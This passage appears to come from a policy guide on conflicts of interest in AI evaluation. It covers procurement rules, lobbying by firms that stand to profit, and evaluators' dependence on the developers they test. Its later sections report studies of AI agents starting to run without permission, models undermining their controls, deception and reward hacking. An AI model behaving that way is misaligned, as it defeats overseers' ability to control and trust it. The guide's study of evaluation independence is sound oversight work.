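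Under the current regulation, a firm that writes the complete specification for an existing product generally cannot supply that product until at least the end of the first production contract. A similar bar applies to firms that help write a work statement, the document that describes what a contractor must do. The second bar does not apply to a sole supplier, to a firm that took part in the development and design work, or when more than one contractor helped write the statement.

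Another exception lets firms sell a product after helping with its specification, provided they helped as representatives of their industry and under government supervision. *Subpart 9.5* gives the example of two toolmakers that represent a trade institute. Two AI testing companies could use the same exception, although both would gain if the specification excluded a third company.

A bidder has **unequal access to information** when it has information from the government that its competitors lack and that could help it win. Suppose an agency hires a company to store and analyse results from several evaluators. The company sees a rival's secret test questions and prices, and a year later the two compete for a contract. Under the current regulation, a contractor that sees other companies' confidential information while advising the government must agree with those companies to protect it and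 to use it only for the purpose for which they supplied it.

Experience does not count as an unfair advantage, even though a company that has already tested models for an agency will know better than a newcomer how long the work takes. The proposed rule also does not count information that a bidder gets from its own private business contacts. An evaluator could therefore learn about unreleased models from the developers that hire it and use that general knowledge in a government bid without having this kind of conflict, though its contracts with the developers might forbid that use.

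A firm has **impaired objectivity** when its other interests could stop it from giving the government impartial advice. The clearest case is a company that evaluates monitoring software for an agency and also sells such software. Another is a company that judges the safety of a model while the model's developer pays it for other work. The current regulation forbids agencies from hiring a contractor to evaluate its own or a competitor's offers without proper safeguards. Under the same regulation, a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not advise the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards.

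The proposed rule goes into more detail, listing contractors that help write rules they may later have to follow, and contractors that advise an agency on a law while advising industry on how to comply with it. A developer that an agency paid to help draft testing rules would have the first conflict, and an evaluator with developers as clients could easily have the second.

However, the proposal is more lenient about impaired objectivity than about unfair competition. A contracting officer could accept some risk of biased advice if the agency could manage the risk and the benefits of hiring the firm outweighed it. Only the head of the agency or a senior delegate could waive an unfair advantage. The leniency is useful in AI because an agency may find that every competent evaluator has worked for a developer. But unfair competition mainly costs the government money and deprives other bidders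 of a contract. If a biased evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a model, people who had no part in the contract may be harmed.

### Where the rules stand after the rewrite

The proposed rule is still not in force. Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act in December 2022. According to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, the Act followed a public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time. The Act set no new standards itself but told the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, to write them, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). The Council had proposed new rules in 2011 and withdrew them ten years later.

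In 2025 the Trump administration began to rewrite the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), but it kept the rules on organisational conflicts of interest almost word for word. *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Schwabe, shows that most of the changes to these rules replace "shall" with "must". Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that the Council left the January 2025 proposal for a separate process.

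CAISSI's parent, the Commerce Department, adopted the rewritten text effective 15 January 2026. *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025), by the department's senior procurement official, says "subsequent policy" will deal with the new conflict rule. For now, a company that sells testing to CAISSI under a procurement contract must follow essentially the old rules.

Agencies are using the rewritten text while the Council turns it into permanent regulation. The first formal proposals came out on 23 June 2026. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy (2026) lists Part 3, on ethics and personal conflicts, among them, but not Part 9, which contains the rules on organisational conflicts. A second set followed on 18 September, and the law firm Wiley expected the last set before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). In July, two Democratic and two Republican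 senators complained that the Council had not carried out the 2022 Act, two years after its deadline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

Because of the delay, the FAR still has no standard clause requiring bidders to disclose organisational conflicts, though some agencies have written their own. The proposed rule would also make contractors promptly report any conflict that arose after they won the work, which would cover a change like Meta's purchase of nearly half of Scale AI. For now, a contracting officer who wants this protection has to write it into the contract.

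The rule will have gaps even if the Council adopts it. As proposed, it exempts commercial products, as well as purchases up to the simplified acquisition threshold, which has been $350,000 for most purchases since October 2025. A single $250,000 test would therefore be exempt. The rule would cover commercial services above the threshold, which should include most evaluation work.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not cover memoranda, research agreements, private audits or the "other transaction" agreements through which the Defense Department pays for many AI prototypes. Grants have their own rules, which the White House budget office proposed to revise in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

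The FAR doesn't cover the invented firm's seat on the standards committee either. The firm could gain $2.5 million a year from the wording of one clause, but no federal rule on organisational conflicts would apply unless the firm also had a relevant government contract. The standards body would have to deal with the conflict under its own rules.

### Shares, job offers and family ties

A firm can be free of conflicts while one of its employees has a serious one. One of its evaluators may own shares in a developer, be married to someone who works there or hope for a job there. A list of the firm's contracts will not reveal these interests.

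If investors value the invented firm at ten times its revenue, an extra $2.5 million a year in revenue adds $25 million to its value, and an employee with 1% of the shares gains $250,000 on paper. An employee who moves to a university and keeps the shares has the same financial interest, but a form that covers only current employers will list that person only as an academic. The form should also cover shares, options and deferred pay from past employers.

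The US criminal law on officials' financial conflicts, 18 U.S.C. § 208, covers an official's own interests and those of a spouse, a minor child and any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. An official who is discussing a post with a testing company must therefore stay out of a decision on its contract, even before receiving an offer. Government ethics rules exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares, but that exemption does not cover stakes in private start-ups.

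The rules on past employers are weaker. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of a contract or other specific matter involving that company if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise them to take part anyway. A general testing standard usually falls outside this rule because it does not concern particular companies. Someone who left a developer last month and sold all their shares in it could therefore help write the government's guidance on testing every developer's models.

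Contractors' employees face narrower rules. The FAR requires companies to screen employees who help the government buy things, for example by writing requirements or evaluating bids. Schwabe notes that companies must forbid these employees to use non-public information for personal gain and have each one sign a non-disclosure agreement. An engineer who only tests models for an agency would usually not be covered. If the agency wants to know about the engineer's shares, it has to ask in the contract.

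### Why a conflict is no accusation of bias

A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that, in past experience, has tended to distort people's judgement. A person can have one without their own judgement being distorted. People often take offence at being told they have a conflict, and Thompson argues that this is because they misunderstand the charge. A rule against evaluators testing their own customers' models, for example, applies to all evaluators, whether or not they are honest.

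Thompson argues against investigating motives instead, because an inquiry thorough enough to discover them would invade people's privacy and take a lot of time. It would also usually fail, since most decisions have several causes and people do not always know their own motives. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* adds that even small gifts may influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient realizing it.

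Readers can judge the quality of an evaluator's work and ignore its finances only if they can repeat the test. Most buyers and legislators cannot, and experts may discover a mistake only after it has done harm. The National Academies also point out that many professional decisions are close calls. If a model completes a cyberattack in 3 of 20 attempts, one evaluator could reasonably call it capable of the attack and another could call it unreliable. When a customer's product launch depends on the answer, a reader cannot tell from the report whether money affected the choice.

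Thompson also advises against rules that tell people to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. Such rules suggest that a conflict becomes real only when somebody gives in to it, and they invite vague accusations. An official should write down a fact that others can check, such as "the firm earns 60% of its revenue from two developers whose models it will assess". Changing a result to please one of those developers would be misconduct, and proving it would require evidence of what the firm did.

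### Non-profits whose donors invest in AI

A non-profit evaluator may depend on a donor who owns part of a developer. The procurement rules and the five steps apply to both non-profits and companies.

Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $5 million gets $2 million a year from a foundation whose founder holds $500 million of one developer's shares. A critical report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost the founder $5 million. The evaluator wouldn't lose money directly, but the foundation could end its grant. The conflict is more serious if the grant comes up for renewal each year, if the foundation chooses which models to test or if no other donor could replace it.

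If the founder has already given the shares to the foundation, the founder no longer profits from them. But the foundation can make larger grants when the developer does well, so the evaluator's future income depends partly on the value of a company it tests. The foundation could reduce that dependence by selling the shares.

Donors' investments could bias a non-profit evaluator for or against AI developers. A donor with shares in one developer might welcome harsh reports about its rivals, and many people who invest in AI also want strict safety rules. A non-profit's record of which developers it has tested and which it has criticised is worth comparing with its donors' holdings. If it has treated developers in which its donors hold shares differently from others, that would not prove bias, since some developers refuse access, but it would be a reason to ask how the non-profit chose which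 developers to test.

### People with strong beliefs about AI

Some people who work on AI safety believe advanced AI could kill everyone. Others think such fears distract from present harms or are an excuse for regulation. Either belief could affect how someone interprets an unclear test result, perhaps more than a small payment would.

Thompson and the National Academies accept that secondary interests need not be financial and can include professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. They say policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it is always more corrupting. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin disputes their approach to the concept of conflict of interest, which he says has long had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy (Rodwin, *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*).

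Treating beliefs as conflicts of interest would do more harm than good. A person's view of how dangerous AI is may come from the expertise an agency wants. A committee that disqualified people for strong views would have to exclude most of those who have studied the subject, as well as their critics. It would be better to appoint people who disagree and require them to give reasons that others can check.

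People can have an interest in a position they believe in. An employee of a campaign group may lose their job by changing position in public. A researcher who invented a test gains recognition if the government adopts it. Both interests belong on the list because the person could gain or lose from the committee's decision, whatever they believe. It helps to ask what someone would lose by changing their mind.

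### An agency that is also a customer

Agencies increasingly buy the kinds of AI systems that they or their partners test, as CAISI's partnership with the General Services Administration illustrates. As customers, agencies have good reason to want honest tests, because they suffer if the products fail.

A government's incentive to find flaws in an AI product can weaken after it buys the product. Suppose a ministry spends $50 million on an AI assistant for its staff, and its own testing office then finds that outsiders can trick the assistant into revealing confidential documents. The ministry would have welcomed this finding before signing the contract, but now it could embarrass the minister, interrupt the staff's work and make it harder for the ministry to fund its next project.

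Some of this is what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, in which an institution has two legitimate duties that require different actions. The ministry has to keep its services running and also protect confidential documents, and officials may disagree in good faith about which should come first. But protecting the minister's reputation is a secondary interest and should carry no weight in the decision.

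An agency that has bought an AI product may want to defend the purchase, and neither the procurement rules nor the criminal law on officials' finances covers that conflict of interest. Someone reading a government test report on an AI product should find out whether the agency had already bought it, who approved the purchase and whether that person could change or delay the report.

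## Judge a company that campaigns for a law it could profit from

Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit led by Gray Swan co-founder Dan Hendrycks, was campaigning for a law that could bring the company customers. The non-profit's lobbying arm co-sponsored the California bill, SB 1047. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes and campaigns for it, while a legislator takes it through the legislature. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors.

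### Gray Swan and SB 1047

The online publication Pirate Wires (2024) made the case against Hendrycks three days after the launch, reporting that the lobbying arm had helped draft the bill and that Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to producing the data auditors would want. The lobbying arm's own counsel said the arm existed partly because the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had contacted the centre. A group that helps a legislator write a bill owes the public more candour than one that only comments on it, so Hendrycks's shares were a real conflict of interest.

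Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it took no position on the bill. It said its products "are not and will not be designed to satisfy" the audit requirements and that it would never become an auditing company. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Giving up the shares did more to address the conflict than the promise about products. A company can change its plans, and a general tool for attacking AI models could help a customer prepare for an audit even if nobody designed it for that. Without shares, Hendrycks would no longer profit if the law increased Gray Swan's sales. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. That estimate is uncertain because the company was very young, but even a tenth of it would have been a lot to give up. Hendrycks still advised the AI developer xAI,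 whose owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill.

The bill's opponents had interests too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and would have had to comply with it. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill in Fortune, and that the article did not mention that her billion-dollar start-up was funded by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. Lovely clearly favours the bill, but Li's readers needed to know about that investment as much as legislators needed to know about Hendrycks's shares. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

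### How SB 813 lost its private regulators

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, had a more direct interest in its bill. It had proposed that states license private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs), to certify AI products whose developers volunteered. Under the first version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would choose the MROs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

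A certificate would have been very valuable to a developer because it would have provided a complete defence if the certified product injured someone or damaged property, unless the misconduct was intentional. The analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

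The controls on the certifiers were weak. The attorney general had to designate at least one MRO and could not change the MRO's plan, and each applicant would audit its own independence. According to the analysis, MROs competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. A coalition of critics doubted that any American organisation except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements.

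In April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to amendments that included conflict-of-interest rules. These would require MROs to report on their directors, donors and income from certification. Much more changed before the bill became law, as shown by the official summary of each version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Role of the private body | Legal value of its approval |
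|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certifies products under its own plan | Near-complete defence against claims for injury or damage |
| April 2025 amendments | The same, but the attorney general sets minimum requirements | The court presumes the developer took due care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| July 2026 amendments | Audits products against a state commission's standards | A court may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |
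| Law of September 2026 | Assesses AI risks after a state agency designates it | No presumption of due care |

The legislature passed the bill on 30 August 2026, and Newsom signed it on 9 September. In the final law, the private bodies became independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for selecting and regulating IVOs by 2028.

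### Who stood to gain from SB 813

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* states that Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, a profile drawn from tax filings, puts Fathom's 2024 revenue at $12.1 million, almost all of it from contributions. The profile does not name the donors, who may own shares in AI companies. A legislator could ask Fathom for a list of its largest donors and their main AI holdings.

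A count of the bill's supporters can also overstate its independent support. According to Cause IQ, Fathom does any lobbying through a separate non-profit, Meridian Governance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists both as supporters, so a simple count would include the same interest twice. Another supporter, Eticas, sells AI audits. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced a letter of support whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Kay Firth-Butterfield. Fathom's website now names Bengio and Firth-Butterfield as affiliates, although they may have joined after signing. Their expertise still counts, but endorsements from people with no tie to Fathom are better evidence of outside support.

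It is unclear whether Fathom still wants to certify AI products. Fathom could gain in other ways, since its staff include a vice president for services to AI assurance providers and a director of member services. Fathom has written that it works with companies that evaluate AI and that legislation is "necessary to fully catalyze this market."

Developers stood to gain most from the early versions, which would have protected them from lawsuits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI still supported the final law, along with a companion law that creates a register of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, the trade association that had welcomed the federal testing centre, opposed both laws. It argued that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing.

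Anthropic has supported independent audits in other proposals. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic and OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic also published a framework in June 2026 that would make independent evaluation mandatory. Neither position is an endorsement of SB 813, whose verification system is voluntary.

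### The charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears about advanced AI. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. A month earlier, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

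Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, because a company that wanted to keep small competitors out of the market would not choose a law that mostly exempts them. It is a weaker answer for large competitors. Anthropic had said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, so a rival that had done less would have to do more to comply. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers worry about safety, because it presents its models as the safer choice. But writing and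 publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a leading model, so the advantage from SB 53 itself was probably small.

A charge of capture requires showing that the law harmed the public and that Anthropic's influence explained its contents. Sacks did not try to show either in his post. He also had interests to declare, as a venture capitalist and a prominent opponent of state AI laws.

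Anthropic has since asked for much stricter rules. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties and a power to block the release of unsafe ones. Such a law could stop Anthropic from selling its own products, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely. It would also create work for evaluators, including Goodfire, in which Anthropic owns shares.

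The framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, as the Assembly committee quotes it, requires that an evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that its reviewers be free of major conflicts. The quoted passage does not mention a developer that owns part of its evaluator. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is probably too small to explain the company's policy, but a legislator who borrows the wording should also cover developers' ownership of evaluators.

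### Bootleggers and Baptists

In his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of alliance behind regulation. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the American South. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups did not need to meet or agree on anything. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to support politicians who did.

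The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later fought SB 1047, applied the idea to AI in 2023. He called people who sincerely fear AI the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but in AI one person can be both. When Pirate Wires wrote about Hendrycks, he was sincerely worried about catastrophe and also owned shares in a company that sold safety tools.

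Yandle's theory explains why a law attracts support, but it cannot show whether the law is good. Closing liquor shops on Sundays might reduce drunkenness or just move sales to bootleggers, and the only way to find out is to look at what people drink.

The theory is most useful for examining a law's details. In 1977, for example, environmentalists and eastern coal producers both supported changes to the US Clean Air Act that led new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Many stations could have cut their emissions more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West, but the choice of scrubbers protected the eastern mines.

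SB 813's original defence against lawsuits deserves similar scrutiny. Many of the scholars who supported the bill wanted independent checks on AI. The Senate analysis suggested that buyers' trust in the certificate might be enough to attract developers without legal protection. Supporters could reply that few developers would volunteer without a stronger incentive. Even so, no other part of the bill was as valuable to developers and certifiers, or could harm an injured person as directly.

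### SawStop and the table-saw rule

SawStop, a table saw maker, had a stronger case for regulation than most AI companies can make, and a more obvious way to profit from it. Its saws pass a small electrical signal through the spinning blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade and pulls it below the table, fast enough to turn a possible amputation into a small cut.

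In April 2003 Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require table saws to have a system that reduces or prevents injuries from contact with the blade. SawStop held patents on this technology. If the commission agreed, other manufacturers would have to invent an alternative, pay SawStop for a licence or leave the market.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that emergency departments treated between 29,500 and 34,600 blade-contact injuries from table saws every year from 2010 to 2021. A special study of 2017 estimated that there were about 2,800 amputations that year. A voluntary industry standard had required better blade guards since 2010, but the number of injuries did not fall, partly because many users take the guards off.

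In 2015 and 2016 UL, which publishes the voluntary standard, held votes on proposals for automatic protection. The commission's staff supported the proposals, but both failed. The commission had begun its own rulemaking in 2011, and in May 2017 it proposed requiring that a saw cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second.

The proposal allowed any technology that passed the test, and the German company Bosch had already built one. In the commission's tests, Bosch's saw cut between 1.8 and 2.5 millimetres into the probe, and SawStop's cut between 1.5 and 2.8. But in January 2017, four months before the commission published its proposal, SawStop had won an order from the US International Trade Commission barring imports of Bosch's saw for infringing two patents. A rival could therefore meet the safety requirement and still be unable to sell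 its saw. Tooltechnic Systems, another German company, bought SawStop that July.

Manufacturers and the Small Business Administration's advocate objected that the rule would create a monopoly. In its revised 2023 proposal, the commission replied that some of SawStop's patents had expired, that the Austrian company Felder had developed a different system and that manufacturers would have three years to comply. It accepted that existing suppliers might have considerable market power for a time. Felder's system was also a poor substitute for a cheap saw. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that the system comes only on industrial saws costing $15,000 or more, and that Bosch never resumed American sales even after settling with SawStop.

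The economic evidence still favoured the rule. The commission expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, mainly from avoiding amputations. For bench saws, the most common type, it based its low estimate of manufacturing costs on SawStop's figures and its high estimate on the middle of the range given by the Power Tool Institute, which represents SawStop's competitors. But the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to at least $400, and total sales could fall by 17 to 50 per cent.

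The commission left royalties out of these costs because they only move money from one party to another. That is normal in economic analysis, but it omits the figure most relevant to the conflict of interest. If SawStop had collected $30 on every saw sold, it would have earned between $9.6 million and $16.2 million a year, based on the commission's forecasts of roughly 321,000 to 540,000 annual sales. That is a large sum for the patent holder, but only about 1 per cent of the rule's estimated net benefit.

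In February 2024 SawStop (2024) promised to give the public one patent, number 9,724,840, on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. Two commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), were not persuaded. In May they pointed out in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had just sued Felder, whose technology the commission's staff had identified as a possible competitor. According to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, some of the remaining patents appeared to cover any system that reacted quickly enough, whatever technology it used.

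Peter Feldman later became acting chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and in August 2025 it abandoned the table-saw rule. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) said it would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors", without naming SawStop. In the same statement, the commission withdrew a proposal on the disclosure of interests in its own proceedings. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* reports that consumer advocates predicted more amputations. The Federal Register (2025) published the formal notice on 29 September, so any future attempt must start with a new proposal. SawStop's pledge to give up the patent depended on a rule, so the company did not have to do so.

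### Questions to put to the proposer

Legislators should ask whether rivals could comply in practice, not just under the wording of the law. The wording of SawStop's proposal allowed rival designs, but SawStop's patents kept a competitor's working saw out of the country. The company proposing a law should name at least three unrelated companies that could meet the requirement by the deadline, and an official should check with them. In AI, the obstacle is more likely to be a private set of test questions, a long record of past evaluations or access that only a few evaluators have. Fathom's estimate that a handful of organisations could qualify as certifiers pointed to a similar risk.

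Another test is whether the proposer would still support the law if it could not profit from it. Hendrycks gave up his shares and his centre went on supporting SB 1047, which is good evidence that money was not his main reason. Fathom kept sponsoring SB 813 after the bill lost its private regulators and the presumption of due care. That counts in Fathom's favour, but less so if it plans to become an IVO. A legislator could settle the matter by asking Fathom to promise in writing that neither it nor an affiliate will apply to become one.

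A proposal can still be good if the company behind it refuses to step aside, because that company may have the only product that works. The legislator then needs to know what the company would charge and how long it could keep competitors out. SawStop could have published licence terms for all the patents a competitor needed, but it offered a single patent, almost 21 years after its petition.

Readers can test whether the safety evidence stands alone by checking what remains without the proposer's figures. The case for the table-saw rule largely passes this test because the injury counts came from hospitals. Evidence that the technology worked depended partly on SawStop's records of more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, but the commission also ran its own tests. It calculated that the benefits would still clearly exceed the costs if the technology were only 70 per cent effective,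 instead of the 90 per cent it had assumed.

Most proposals to prevent AI catastrophes are hard to support with independent evidence. The disasters have not happened, so there are no records of harm to count, and much of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from developers or from evaluators who sell tests. A legislator can ask a government laboratory or a university to repeat the most important test. If nobody can repeat it, it makes sense to begin with cheaper duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing safety plans, before requiring companies to buy a particular service.

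If a proposal has good safety evidence but would leave rivals unable to comply, officials should try to change the commercial terms before rejecting the safety measure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not do this alone, because it has no power to license patents or control prices. It would have needed a binding promise from SawStop before issuing the rule, or help from Congress. A legislature has more freedom, and can make a company's AI test compulsory on the condition that the company licenses it to competitors at a fixed price.

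## Check an evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates

Evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, read its training records or interview the people who built it. The developer can refuse or set conditions, so an evaluator may depend on a company that doesn't pay it. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, but its 2026 reports on them rely on models and records that those companies chose to share.

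### Six kinds of dependence

Anyone planning to rely on an evaluator's report can check for each of these.

| Dependence | How it could weaken the report | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A critical report may cost the evaluator its next contract | The developer's share of the evaluator's income |
| Free computing | The developer decides how much testing the evaluator can do | The amount, and whether the evaluator could have paid for it |
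| Access | The developer can narrow the work or end it | The requests the developer refused, and who could stop the work |
| Publication | The developer can remove evidence or delay the report | The redaction clause, and who receives the full version |
| Investors | A shareholder may gain from a particular result | The evaluator's shareholders, including the developer's rivals |
| Future jobs | Staff may not want to offend a likely employer | Recent jobs, current job talks and any waiting period |

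A non-profit evaluator can replace fees with donations, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. In February and March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor particularly relevant.

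Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is good practice, but the other concessions are worse for readers. A legislator would probably like to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. Because a company could withdraw without public notice, readers also cannot tell whether a fifth took part and then left. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies could not veto the public report, though they could veto some of METR's earlier ones.

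### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who get temporary access to a developer's internal models, tools or staff.

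Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

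Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, because Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an internal model deceived its testers. It will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management would know.

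Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a six-person Apollo team works inside OpenAI. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo plans to publish two reports. Under the redaction terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

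Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. An employee outside the approved group therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo in private.

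In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One had been METR's technical contact during its inquiry into OpenAI's agents, and another was a founding member of Apollo. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings may make staff hesitate to talk to an assessor.

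Apollo also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software for monitoring AI agents. A finding that OpenAI's own monitors missed covert misbehaviour would help sell that software. Readers of Apollo's reports should ask whether OpenAI is a customer or might become one.

METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, and METR decides what to investigate within it. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but if OpenAI kept choosing the runs in later assessments, it could steer METR away from the ones that worried its staff.

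Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own software to monitor and debug training, and their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI should not present it as an outside check. Mowshowitz also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an approach from OpenAI to buy it, which suggests its founders value their independence, though OpenAI could try again.

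Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained, saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This public complaint is useful evidence of Apollo's independence, because Apollo made it while still relying on OpenAI for access.

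In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company trained a model badly. Any delay should have a fixed limit. OpenAI has protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a reader should find out how long the cooling-off period lasts and whether it covers job talks that begin during an assessment.

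### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators employee-level access before OpenAI did. METR was already working at Anthropic by then, so the terms below do not show whether Anthropic will keep that promise.

METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but used free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when people use a model.

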